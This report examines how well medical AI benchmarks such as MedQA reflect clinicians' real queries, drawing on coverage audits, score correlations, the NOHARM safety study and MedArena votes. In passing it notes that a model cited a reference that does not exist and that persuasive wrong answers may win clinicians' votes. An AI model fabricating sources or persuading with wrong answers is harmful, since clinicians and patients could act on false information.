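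Many entries are requests for a piece of writing. One MedArena user wanted a letter, with citations, appealing an insurer's refusal to pay for empagliflozin, a drug for diabetes and heart failure. Others wanted dot phrases, blocks of standard text that a clinician inserts into a record by typing a short code. A multiple-choice item could test whether a model recognizes the best of four appeal letters, but not whether it can write one. The clinician also cares how much of the draft needs correcting, which an answer key can't measure.

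A query can come with answer options and still have no agreed answer. One MedArena user asked for the "best treatment option for tennis elbow" and listed five, from cortisone to red light. Doctors could defend more than one of these, depending on the cost and how soon the patient needs relief. Ely and colleagues give the example of a woman at full term whose waters have broken but who is not in labor. The question is whether she should come to the hospital now, at 3 a.m., or could wait four hours. The better option may depend on how far away she lives and whether she has a fever, so a useful reply would ask about both.

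Some answers are correct only at a certain time or place. A MedArena user asked how the 2021 guidelines for diagnosing CIDP, an autoimmune nerve disease, differ from the 2010 ones. MedQA dates from 2020, so it can't include that question. Another user explained a vote by citing a 2024 guideline update on when to start bicarbonate supplements. In the Chinese log, someone asked whether an attending physician can perform level-III surgery, a category of complex operations. According to GPT's reply, this could depend on the hospital and the doctor's training, and the answer key to a national exam can't reflect every hospital's rules.

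Clinicians also ask follow-up questions. In about 20% of MedArena conversations, the user replied to the models at least once before voting. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how physicians shorten their requests as a conversation goes on. They refer to an earlier finding with a pronoun, leave out the verb, or write "given all this" for everything discussed so far. A doctor who has just asked for a patient's potassium might type only "and creatinine?", whereas an exam item has to make sense on its own.

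Du and colleagues built 324 four-turn conversations around hospital records to test models on such requests. Language models generated the physicians' queries, so the queries don't show how often doctors write this way. However, a physician and trained annotators rated their realism 4.37 out of 5 on average.

Follow-up turns are hard to include in a fixed test because they depend on the previous answer. If one model recommends a drug and another asks about kidney function, the clinician will reply to each differently, and the two models will no longer be answering the same question. About four in five MedArena conversations ended after a single query, so tests with one question and one answer match the more common case. The 20% that continued may understate how often clinicians follow up in ordinary use, since MedArena users have to read two answers at every turn.

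## Audits of what the benchmarks cover

Researchers audit a benchmark's questions to check how fully they cover clinicians' work. They sort the questions by topic, purpose and the information supplied, then compare the total in each category with a measure of clinical need, such as the reasons people visit a doctor.

### A profile of 18,707 health queries

In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), all at Apple, audited only the consumer queries in six public benchmarks of health questions. None of the six is closed, so the multiple-choice format can't explain any gaps in what they cover, and switching to open-ended evaluation would not close those gaps by itself.

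| Benchmark | Kind of query | Queries | With lab results | With imaging reports | With raw record text | About managing a condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthSearchQA | Web searches | 3,173 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| MashQA (test portion) | Short web questions | 3,490 | under 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% |
| MedRedQA (test portion) | Posts to a forum where physicians reply | 5,081 | 17.7% | 13.0% | 1.8% | 11.0% |
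| HealthBench | Simulated conversations | 3,692 | 2.2% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 8.0% |
| GoogleFitbit Sleep | Prompts with data from wearable devices | 1,521 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GoogleFitbit Fitness | Prompts with data from wearable devices | 1,750 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All six | | 18,707 | 5.2% | 3.8% | 0.6% | 5.5% |

The team described each query with 16 fields in three groups. The context fields include the patient's age group, any test results, and whether the query is clear enough to answer. The topic fields give the body system, the specialty and any major disease the user mentions. The intent fields cover how risky the situation is and what the user wants, from general education to advice on how urgently to seek care. Standard disease codes would not have worked because they require a diagnosis, which most consumers don't have.

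A simple program tagged the Fitbit prompts, which all have the same structure, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tagged the rest by following written definitions and rules. The team had produced the 3,271 Fitbit prompts by splitting 857 case studies into three or five questions each, so they are overrepresented in the totals. Without them, the share with laboratory results would rise from 5.2% to 6.4%, and the share about managing a condition from 5.5% to 6.7%.

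A bigger problem with the totals is that they average over very different benchmarks. More than 90% of the queries with laboratory results come from MedRedQA. A developer who tests a model only on HealthBench's consumer conversations will see laboratory results in about one query in 45, and raw text from a medical record in only 17 queries. If a model answered 80% of those 17 correctly, the margin of error would be about 19 points either way, so the benchmark can't measure how well a model reads medical records.

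### How far to trust the tags

To check GPT-5.2's tags, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 tag 4,967 HealthBench queries with the same instructions. The two models agreed on 90% of tags, with an average kappa of 0.77. Two physicians then reviewed 80 of the queries without knowing which model had assigned which tag, and judged about 97% of GPT-5.2's tags reasonable. The models had disagreed on half of those 80 queries, so the sample was harder than average.

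"Reasonable" is a lenient standard. The physicians judged only topic, intent and risk, not the tags for laboratory results and imaging, where the two models matched 83% of the time. Neither check included MedRedQA, the source of most of those results. Tagging errors could therefore change the 5.2% figure somewhat, though they would hardly make laboratory results common.

The tags are least useful for measuring how often queries lack information needed to answer them. The two models' tags for whether a query needed clarification matched 93% of the time, but kappa was only 0.17 because nearly all the tags were "no". This audit therefore can't show how well the benchmarks cover the incomplete queries that clinicians often send.

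### Choosing the measure of clinical need

In a US survey, chronic conditions were the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices, while 5.5% of benchmark queries were about managing a condition. Preventive care accounted for 23% of visits and 2.7% of queries. Rajkomar and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks badly underrepresent both.

That probably overstates the gap. Each query has only one main intent, so a question about the dose of a diabetes drug would presumably count as a medication question (9.0% of the total) and not as managing a condition. People also ask chatbots about different things than they see doctors about. The paper cites an analysis of more than 500,000 health conversations on Microsoft Copilot, nearly one in five of which concerned the user's own symptoms or condition. The closest categories in the audit, symptoms and managing a condition, make up about 30%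 of the benchmark queries. If the categories are comparable, these questions are a larger share of the benchmarks than of Copilot health conversations.

The figures on age have a similar weakness. Children appear in 6.4% of the queries and people of 65 or over in 4.6%, and the paper describes the other 89% as assuming a "standard adult". But those queries are tagged as involving an adult of unspecified age, and the median HealthSearchQA query is seven words long, so many of the people behind them could be over 65. These queries still leave a gap in coverage, because a question that doesn't give the patient's age can't test whether a model lowers a dose for an 80-year-old. Of the 861 queries that involve an older adult, 659 are Fitbit prompts about sleep or exercise.

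The audit's main limitation for studying clinicians is that it excludes their queries. The team removed 1,327 queries that GPT-5.2 attributed to health professionals. All but 19 came from HealthBench and made up about a quarter of that benchmark. Among the remaining queries, only 25 asked for a document summary, the most common request in Stanford's records, and 47 asked for help drafting a message or letter. The removed queries may well include more of both.

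Exam sets don't share all of these gaps. Xiao and colleagues note that cases in medical question sets typically include the patient's history and laboratory data, so MedQA probably tests laboratory interpretation more than HealthBench's consumer conversations do. However, the writer of an exam item has already selected the relevant values.

### Audits that include the exam sets

Other audits assess whole benchmarks instead of individual questions. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* sorted its 39 benchmarks into 21 that test knowledge, 15 that test practice and three that test both. Most of the practice-based benchmarks are recent, so the balance is shifting toward practice.

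*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* also contrasts scores of 84–90% on knowledge benchmarks with 45–69% on practice benchmarks, and treats the difference as a measure of how poorly exam knowledge carries over to practice. Subtracting one score from the other isn't justified, because the 60% for HealthBench is a share of the available points, not of questions answered correctly. A model that gave a safe but incomplete answer to every HealthBench question could score 60% without getting any of them wrong in the exam sense. The practice benchmarks may also be harder.

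Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, scored 56 medical benchmarks against a checklist of 46 criteria, from the choice of task to long-term maintenance. A language model proposed scores from each benchmark's paper and documentation, and three researchers with experience in clinical informatics corrected them. The team found that 37 benchmarks (66%) were not diverse or representative enough. Half did not align with any formal medical standard, such as the international disease codes, and 31 had no clear data audit or expert review. The team blames the convenience of exam questions, which are much easier to obtain than data from clinical work.

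The reviewers used only public material, so a benchmark would have lost points if its developers had checked its coverage but not reported it. Some criteria matter more than others for clinicians' questions. Disease codes make it easier to count the conditions a benchmark covers, but a set of requests for appeal letters could be very useful without them. The most relevant figure here is the 66%, which means that most developers had not shown that their questions represent the patients or tasks they claim to cover.

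### How often researchers use real patient data

Researchers often test models on their own questions instead of a published benchmark. Suhana Bedi, who also led the "none" experiment on MedQA, reviewed such studies with colleagues in *JAMA* in January 2025. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* summarizes their results. Only 5% of the 519 studies used data from real patient care. Of the studies, 95.4% measured accuracy, 15.8% measured fairness, and only 1.2% examined calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. Writing prescriptions and assigning billing codes each made up 0.2% of the tasks, or about one study apiece.

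Bedi and colleagues later built MedHELM, a suite of medical benchmarks meant to cover more of this work. According to *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026), MedHELM combines 35 datasets with a list of 121 medical tasks that clinicians validated. At most 35 of those tasks can have their own dataset, so even this suite has to use performance on some tasks as a proxy for performance on others.

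A much larger review has since found a higher share of studies with real data. In *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) used language models to find and sort 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025.

| What the study used | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real patient data | 1,048 | 23% |
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40% |
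| Exam-style tasks | 1,704 | 37% |

The two reviews' figures of 5% and 23% can't be read as a rise, because the reviews selected studies differently and may have defined real data differently. Reviews of single specialties found shares closer to 23%. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, 45 of 187 studies (24%) used real patient data, and another 48 did not describe their data well enough to tell. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* reports 32%, but from only 31 studies. In all four reviews, most studies tested models on something other than real patient data.

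Using real patient data is also different from using real clinician queries. A doctor who asks for the usual dose of propofol supplies no patient data. Xiao and colleagues describe studies that turn hospital records into closed questions, in which a model predicts how long a patient will stay in hospital by choosing from a few ranges. Such a test would count as using real data, though few clinicians would phrase the question that way.

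### When coverage changes a ranking

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models and its clinicians send four types of query. The weights below roughly follow the mix of queries on MedArena, and the scores are invented.

| Type of query | Weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Treatment and guidelines | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Cases and diagnosis | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
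| Communication, documents and other | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

If the exam tests only medical knowledge, model A wins by five points. To find out which model is better for the hospital's whole mix of queries, multiply each score by its weight and add the results:

A = 0.33 × 0.95 + 0.33 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.14 × 0.60 = 0.82

B = 0.33 × 0.90 + 0.33 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.82 + 0.14 × 0.85 = 0.86

Model B scores about four points higher overall, and 3.5 of those points come from its 25-point lead on documents, the smallest category. B's two-point lead on cases adds less than half a point, and A's lead on knowledge cancels out B's lead on treatment. The two models would therefore score almost the same on a benchmark that left out documents, even though it would cover 86% of the queries.

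Whether A or B scores higher also depends on who is asking. If 60% of the queries were about medical knowledge, 20% about treatment, 15% about cases and 5% about documents, A would score half a point higher. In a department that mostly wanted letters and notes, B would score much higher. A benchmark with MedArena's mix would therefore suit some hospitals better than others. Publishing a separate score for each type of query is more useful, because buyers can then apply their own weights. The example also understates what real licensing exams cover, since they test more than medical knowledge.

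A gap in coverage doesn't always change the ranking. A's overall lead over B is the sum, across the types, of

weight × (A's score − B's score)

If A is better on every type, each term is positive and A scores higher overall whatever the weights. The order can change only if each model is better on at least one type. Lower scores on the missing type are not enough to change it. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* cites a study in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written cases to 62.7% in conversations with several turns. A hospital would want to know about a drop of that size, but an equal drop for every model would not change their order.

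Content audits can't show whether real models' strengths differ in this way, because they count questions without comparing models' scores on them. Rajkomar and colleagues acknowledge this limit, claiming only that evidence is missing for the neglected queries, not that models answer them worse. Models' strengths can differ, however. The three medically trained versions of Apertus-70B ranked in opposite order on MedQA and HealthBench.

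## Studies correlating benchmark scores with clinical tasks

The three versions of Apertus-70B ranked differently on an exam than on another kind of test. A hospital that chooses models by their MedQA scores needs to know how often this happens, which requires results for many models on both an exam and clinical tasks. The checklist in *Beyond the Leaderboard* covers this kind of evidence but requires little of it. A benchmark developer gets half marks for discussing in theory how scores might relate to clinical performance, and full marks for a small clinical check.

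### Lower scores and changed rankings

*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* concludes that exam scores are "insufficient and misleading proxies for clinical readiness." Its main evidence is the gap between 84–90% on knowledge benchmarks and 45–69% on practice benchmarks. These figures come from separate studies, so they don't show how the same models ranked on both kinds of test. Here are three invented models whose scores fall within the review's ranges:

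| Model | Exam | Practical test, version 1 | Practical test, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 69% | 45% |
| B | 87% | 57% | 57% |
| C | 84% | 45% | 69% |

The average drop is 30 points in both versions. In version 1 the exam picks the best model for practical work, and in version 2 it picks the worst. Spearman's rho measures this difference:

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. In version 1 every d is 0, so rho is 1. In version 2 models A and C each move two places between the rankings, so the sum of d² is 8 and rho is 1 − 48/24 = −1. The review's ranges are consistent with both results, so evidence on rankings has to come from studies that tested the same models on both benchmarks and clinical tasks.

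### How Kim and Yoon measured the link

In the largest such study, Kim and Yoon compiled published results instead of testing models themselves. They searched for papers published between January 2023 and January 2025 in which researchers had tested at least three language models on a clinical task. They used a language model to help screen abstracts and full texts, and narrowed 19,322 search results to 168 studies. These contained 195 tasks and 702 scores for 85 models. For each model on each task, they kept one score, preferably from the simplest prompt, and converted it to a scale from 0 to 100. They excluded evaluations with fewer than 20 samples.

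The benchmark scores also came from published papers, technical reports and developers' descriptions of their models. Kim and Yoon looked for the scores of 138 models on nine medical sets (MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the six MMLU subjects) and could not find 42.4% of them. They filled the gaps by imputation, estimating each missing score from the available ones. If a model did well on MedMCQA and clinical knowledge, for instance, the procedure gives it a high estimate for college medicine. It goes through the benchmarks repeatedly until the estimates settle. When Kim and Yoon hid a tenth of the known scores as a check, the estimates were off by two points on average.

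They then compared the models' rankings on each benchmark with their rankings on each clinical task and combined the results, giving somewhat more weight to tasks with more samples. MedQA's rank correlation (rho) with the clinical tasks was 0.59. The medical benchmarks correlated much more strongly with one another, with an average rho of 0.79.

MedQA predicted clinical performance best among the 15 benchmarks in the study, but its lead was small. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had a correlation of 0.54, and the programming test HumanEval had one of 0.52. The correlations were lower for two medical benchmarks, PubMedQA (0.39) and MMLU's anatomy questions (0.30). A hospital choosing among the models of 2023 and 2024 could have ranked them by GSM8K score and done almost as well as with MedQA. MedQA therefore probably predicts clinical performance largely because it reflects a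 model's general ability, which a mathematics test also reflects.

### Where MedQA predicted well and badly

| Clinical task | Tasks compared | Rho with MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 5 | 0.80 |
| Clinical knowledge | 25 | 0.70 |
| Diagnosis | 26 | 0.70 |
| Answering patients | 7 | 0.52 |
| Overall management | 14 | 0.48 |
| Information extraction | 13 | 0.28 |

MedQA scores correlated most strongly with performance on the tasks that most resemble MedQA's own items, which mainly ask for a diagnosis, a treatment or a medical fact. Overall management covers longer-term decisions about a patient's care. Information extraction means finding particular facts in a text. Of the six tasks, it is the closest to the most common request at Stanford, a summary of the patient's record. If the correlation of 0.28 is right, a hospital that wants a model mainly to summarize records learns little from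 the model's MedQA score.

The source of the questions made a similar difference. Rho was 0.76 for tasks based on specialists' board exams and 0.54 for those based on clinical vignettes. Oddly, general internal medicine had the lowest rho of any medical field, 0.38 over 22 tasks, even though a licensing exam tests general medicine.

Some of this variation is surely noise, because the average task compared only 3.6 models. With three models, rho can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Even if the exam and the clinical task were unrelated, rho would be at least 0.5 half the time. An average over five such tasks could easily be off by 0.3, so the 0.80 for treatment means little. The contrast between diagnosis and information extraction is more reliable because it is based on 26 diagnosis tasks and 13 extraction tasks.

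The main result also seems to rest on fewer than half of the 195 tasks that Kim and Yoon collected. The breakdown by source includes only 94 tasks, and their average, weighted by the number of tasks in each group, is 0.59.

### Which way the flaws push the result

Two thirds of the "clinical" scores (463 of 702) came from multiple-choice questions, and 39% came from board exams and quizzes, so the study largely correlates one exam with others. This should push rho up, because a model that is good at picking the right option will do well on both. The effect looks small, however, since rho was 0.60 for the multiple-choice tasks and 0.55 for tasks where people rated the models' answers. But the human-rated tasks are not necessarily realistic either. Some consisted of common questions from patients, which are easier to answer than a doctor's query about a particular patient.

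The small number of models per task lowers rho. If two adjacent models in a ranking of three swap places, rho falls from 1 to 0.5, while the same swap among 100 models hardly changes it. Kim and Yoon calculated the correlations between benchmarks over dozens of models, so comparing 0.59 with 0.79 isn't entirely fair.

They also report Kendall's tau, which doesn't have this problem because it counts pairs of models:

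tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

MedQA's tau was 0.52 with clinical performance and 0.66 with the other medical benchmarks. If there are no ties, MedQA ordered about 76% of pairs of models the same way as the clinical task and about 83% the same way as another medical benchmark, compared with 50% expected by chance. The gap between exams and clinical tasks remains, but it is smaller than it appears from the two values of rho. If scores are normally distributed, a tau of 0.52 corresponds to a rho of about 0.71 in a large group of models.

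The missing scores hardly affect the result for MedQA, because Kim and Yoon found MedQA scores for 129 of the 138 models. Most of the gaps were in the six MMLU subjects, where more than half of the scores were missing. Because the procedure estimated those scores from the other benchmarks, the MMLU subjects probably look more alike as predictors than they really are. Estimation errors would lower the subjects' correlations with clinical work, but an estimate that combines several benchmarks could also predict that work better than the real score would have.

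Errors in the clinical scores also lower rho. On a task with 20 questions, a model that scores 70% has a margin of error of 20 points either way. More than half of the evaluations involved OpenAI's GPT models, and many papers didn't name the version, so Kim and Yoon guessed it, and some of their guesses must be wrong. They assumed each of these papers used the latest version available three months before a journal received it, or six months before a conference published it.

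Such errors affected another part of the study, where Kim and Yoon combined all the tasks into one estimate of clinical ability for each model. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored above the human pass mark, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored below it. Kim and Yoon warn that the Llama estimate is very uncertain because few studies linked that model to the others.

The figure of 0.59 probably understates how well MedQA predicted performance on the tasks in these studies. But those tasks were more like exams than most clinicians' queries are, so the figure for real queries could well be lower. The published data are not enough to calculate either correction.

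### Why a moderate correlation may not help with the best models

A model that scores 40% on MedQA will almost certainly give worse treatment advice than one that scores 95%. The scores are much less useful for comparing models at 95% and 96%, because differences the exam doesn't measure, such as whether a model asks about allergies, can easily matter more than one percentage point. A correlation across all models includes both kinds of comparison, and the ones between models with very different scores raise it. When the people or models being compared have similar scores, the correlation falls, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

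A standard formula estimates the size of the fall:

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is the correlation across all models, r′ is the expected correlation within a narrower group, and u is the standard deviation of scores in that group divided by the standard deviation among all models. In a bell curve, about two thirds of the models score within one standard deviation of the average.

Suppose the leading models' scores are 30% as spread out as those of all models, so u is 0.3. With Kim and Yoon's correlation of 0.59, the numerator is 0.59 × 0.3 = 0.177, the denominator is √(1 − 0.348 + 0.031) = 0.827, and r′ is about 0.21. If scores are normally distributed, the model with the higher exam score would also do better on the clinical tasks in about 57% of pairs.

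The spread for Kim and Yoon's medical benchmarks taken together was about 20 points. The table uses that figure to show how the expected correlation shrinks.

| Spread among the models compared | u | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 1 | 0.59 |
| 10 points | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| 6 points | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 2 points | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 1 point | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The top eleven models on the Vals AI list were within 0.71 points of one another, so the standard deviation of their scores was less than half a point, which is below the last row of the table. A higher initial correlation doesn't help much. With r at 0.71 and u at 0.3, r′ is only 0.29.

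This is only an illustration. The formula is for ordinary correlations, not rank correlations. It also assumes that clinical performance rises linearly with the exam score, and that it varies as much among models with the same high score as among models with the same low score. If the best models are also very similar in clinical work, the correlation among them could be higher than the formula predicts, although choosing the right one would then matter less. The models in each of Kim and Yoon's tasks may already have been more alike than the full set of 85, in which case this narrower range has lowered the 0.59 and the correlation across all models is higher.

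### The same pattern in Medmarks

Results from *Medmarks* make it possible to look at leading models directly. The project ran 61 models on tasks with checkable answers, mostly closed questions but also medical calculations and coding. It then ran 12 of them on open-ended tasks, where language models judged the answers. A model's overall win rate is its average win rate against the other models, with somewhat more weight for larger datasets:

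overall win rate = sum of (log N × win rate) / sum of (log N)

N is the number of questions in a dataset. Because of the logarithm, a dataset with 10,000 questions counts twice as much as one with 100, rather than 100 times as much. The ranks below cover only the 12 models with scores on both kinds of test.

| Model | Rank on checkable tasks | Rank on open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 8 |
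| GPT-5.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 1 |
| GLM 4.7 | 5 | 9 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 6 | 5 |
| Baichuan-M3 | 7 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b (high effort) | 8 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 9 | 11 |
| Baichuan-M2 | 10 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-20b (high effort) | 11 | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B Thinking | 12 | 12 |

Rho is 0.55 over all 12 models, close to Kim and Yoon's figure, but −0.14 over the eight that did best on the checkable tasks. The checkable tasks did identify the weaker models, since three of the bottom four stayed in the bottom four, but they did not predict the order of the top eight.

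Eight models are too few to establish that the true correlation among the leading models is zero, and one model strongly affects the result. Without Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which fell from first to eighth, rho still falls toward zero, from 0.71 for the remaining 11 models to 0.14 for the top seven.

The choice of judges may also have affected the order. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini judged nearly all the open-ended datasets, in most cases together with a model from Google or xAI, and OpenAI's models finished first, second and fourth. If GPT-5 mini gives higher scores to answers written in the style of OpenAI's models, some of the reordering is unrelated to medical ability. The open-ended tasks also include patients' questions about their medicines and notes on surgical procedures, so the ranking isn't specific to clinicians' queries.

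### The same questions with and without options

When two model rankings differ, the cause could be the answer format or the content of the tasks. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026) isolates the effect of format by giving 23 models the same questions with and without answer options. The questions are grouped into conversations about hospital discharge summaries, the reports that doctors write when a patient goes home. The version without options used a random sample of 200 conversations with 3,286 questions, and GPT-5.4 graded the free-text answers against reference answers.

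Removing the answer options barely changed the models' ranking here, although it lowered scores sharply in several of the exam experiments. Rho between the two formats was 0.88 for questions about the content of the summaries and 0.89 for questions about which passages supported the answer.

Every question in this test has a reference answer, so even the free-text version is much more like an exam than a request for a treatment plan would be. The result also covers all 23 models together, and the order of the top models could have changed more than the overall ranking did. It is still good evidence that format alone doesn't explain the much weaker correlations in other studies. Most of the difference probably comes from asking models to do different tasks.

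### Harmful advice in real consultations

NOHARM is a benchmark made from questions that doctors had asked about their patients. At Stanford, a primary care doctor can send a specialist a written question and get advice without the specialist seeing the patient. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, selected 100 of these consultations, ten in each of ten specialties, from a database of 16,399. They removed identifying details, and reviewers made minor changes or added missing details in 61% of the cases. The cases still had much of the uncertainty that exam writers remove.

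The cases had no single correct answer, so to grade responses the team listed the actions a doctor might take in each case. Eight language models generated both good and bad actions, such as ordering a particular test or starting a particular drug, and 4,249 remained after duplicates were merged. Three physicians, most of them specialists, rated each action on a nine-point scale for whether its benefits outweighed its harms. They also rated how badly a patient could be hurt if a doctor took a wrong action or left out a right one. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed that it was.

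The 31 models in the study received three main scores:

- Safety adds up the harm in each case. A mild error costs 1 point, a moderate one 5 and a severe one 25, and a case can lose at most 25 points. With one moderate and two mild errors, a model loses 7 of 25 points and scores 72% for the case. One severe error reduces the score to zero.
- Completeness is the share of cases in which the model recommended every action whose omission would cause at least moderate harm.
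- Restraint is the share of clearly appropriate actions among those a model recommended, leaving out the harmful ones, so it falls when a model suggests many things of doubtful value.

The best model made at least one severe error in about 9% of cases, and the worst did so in 22%. A program that always advised only reassurance would have done so in about 29%. Errors of omission, such as failing to order a critical test, made up 77% of severe errors.

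Wu and colleagues compared these scores with five existing benchmarks. According to their abstract, safety correlates only moderately (0.61 to 0.64) with "existing AI and medical knowledge benchmarks." The 0.61 is for GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and the 0.64 is for LMArena, a website where the public votes on chatbots' answers. Neither is a medical benchmark. MedQA had no statistically significant correlation with safety, and none of the five benchmarks had one with completeness.

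A correlation that isn't significant can still be real. Even with MedQA scores for all 31 models, a correlation below about 0.35 would not have been distinguishable from chance, and the correction for multiple comparisons raised that threshold further. Range restriction probably also lowered the correlation. All but one of the models had come out within the previous year, so their MedQA scores must have been closer together than those in Kim and Yoon's data, which include models from early 2023.

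MedQA predicted only one NOHARM score, restraint (rho 0.69, ordinary correlation 0.51). Models with better exam scores made fewer doubtful suggestions, which makes sense because an exam rewards choosing the one best option. But an item whose answer is a single next step can't show whether a model would omit the second and third, and omissions were the main source of severe harm in these consultations.

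In NOHARM's analysis of single models together with groups of models that checked one another's advice, the safest had a middling level of restraint. Greater restraint tended to go with lower completeness (a correlation of −0.69). OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest restraint of the single models, at 69%, and the lowest completeness. It recommended everything essential in only 28% of cases, compared with 67% for LiSA 1.0, a clinical AI tool that looks up medical references.

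The consultations came from outpatient care at one academic center, and the ratings reflect how doctors at such centers practice, so the results may not apply to hospital wards or routine visits. But the questions resemble what clinicians ask much more closely than the tasks in Kim and Yoon's study do. For a hospital that wants a model to advise its primary care doctors, the lack of a link between MedQA scores and completeness is a better reason for caution than the overall figure of 0.59.

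## Blinded comparisons on clinicians' own questions

In NOHARM, physicians rated possible actions one at a time. Several groups have instead shown clinicians whole answers to questions that doctors asked at work, blinding them to which model wrote each answer. Without blinding, a doctor who already trusts a product would probably rate its answers higher.

### MedArena's votes and ratings

MedArena picks two models at random for each question and labels their answers only A and B. The clinician votes for A, B, a tie or neither. Wu and colleagues collected 1,571 votes on 12 models between March and November 2025.

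Twelve models make 66 possible pairs, which leaves about 24 votes for each pair. If a model wins half of 24 votes, the margin of error is about 20 points either way, so the direct results between two models say very little. The Bradley-Terry model gets more out of the same votes by giving every model a single rating, R. The chance that model i beats model j depends only on the difference between their ratings:

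P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri) / 400))

Software then searches for the set of ratings that makes the votes most probable. If GPT-4o usually beats a Llama model that does about as well as o1, those votes count in favor of GPT-4o over o1, even if the two have rarely been compared directly. Wu and colleagues describe the formula in words without giving its scale, so the 400 used here is the convention from chess.

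GPT-4o has a rating of 1103 and o1 has 981. On the Elo scale used in chess, GPT-4o would be expected to win about two in three votes against o1, ignoring ties (1 / (1 + 10^(−122/400)) = 0.67). Yet o1 came first on the Vals AI list for MedQA.

The last column of the table shows how the five models that Bedi and colleagues also tested scored on the 68 unaltered MedQA questions from their "none" experiment.

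| Model | MedArena rating | 95% interval | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1128 | 1093–1173 | – |
| GPT-4o | 1103 | 1074–1138 | 85.3% |
| Perplexity Sonar (Llama 3.1) | 1021 | 983–1064 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1007 | 959–1056 | 92.6% |
| o3-mini | 992 | 955–1040 | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 989 | 939–1041 | 80.9% |
| o1 | 981 | 934–1033 | – |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 952 | 899–1008 | – |
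| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 865 | 812–921 | 88.2% |

Over those five models, Spearman's rho between MedQA and the clinicians' votes is only 0.1. Three of the five have almost the same rating, so their order is close to arbitrary, but reordering them could not raise rho above 0.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two more exam questions correctly than GPT-4o but was rated 238 points lower on MedArena. Five models and 68 questions are not much evidence, but there is no sign in them that models with higher exam scores also got higher ratings from clinicians.

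The table omits Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose interval is 400 points wide. Wu and colleagues also left two newer models out of their main table because they had too few votes. Their abstract still lists one of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the top three, but with so few votes that ranking is very uncertain.

### What the voters rewarded

Clinicians gave a written reason for 153 of their votes, fewer than one in ten, and those who wrote reasons may not be typical. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, a fifth accuracy, and a tenth references or up-to-date guidelines. One voter complained that a model "seems to have pulled up a reference which does not exist." Another found an answer unwieldy and wanted a brief one.

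Votes like these could reflect formatting as much as content. To check, Wu and colleagues added each answer's length, headers, lists, bold text and citations to the Bradley-Terry model. Bold text increased an answer's chance of winning a vote, lists reduced it, and the other three features had no reliable effect. The adjusted ratings correlated at 0.96 with the original ones. GPT-4o moved slightly ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and stayed 116 points above o1, so these features don't explain why GPT-4o beat o1, which had better exam results.

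But the adjustment covers only what a program can count. A confident tone or a fluent explanation can also win votes, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that persuasive wrong answers may do better than they should. The short voting times make this more likely. The median vote took 55 seconds, while the median preferred answer had 4,386 characters and the median rejected one 3,804, or roughly 1,300 words in total. Most voters must have skimmed, because reading both answers in that time would require several times the normal reading speed.

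Clinicians know better than anyone else what they wanted from their own questions. But when they ask because they don't know the answer, they are poorly placed to notice mistakes in the response. MedArena's ratings are therefore a reasonable measure of which answers clinicians like, but a much weaker measure of accuracy.

### The same systems on an exam and on hospital queries

Comparing MedArena with MedQA requires taking exam scores from another study. Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues at NYU Langone instead gave both kinds of test to the same systems, three general models and two clinical AI tools (OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI). Their paper, *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026.

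All five systems answered 500 MedQA questions, 500 HealthBench prompts and the 100 queries that clinicians had entered into NYU Langone's private GPT system. For the clinicians' queries, the team added a sixth system, Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results. Three physicians, chosen at random from a group of 12, scored each answer to these queries from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. *Medicine*, Dennstädt's news article on the German site heise, lists the results.

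| System | MedQA | HealthBench (of 100) | Real queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
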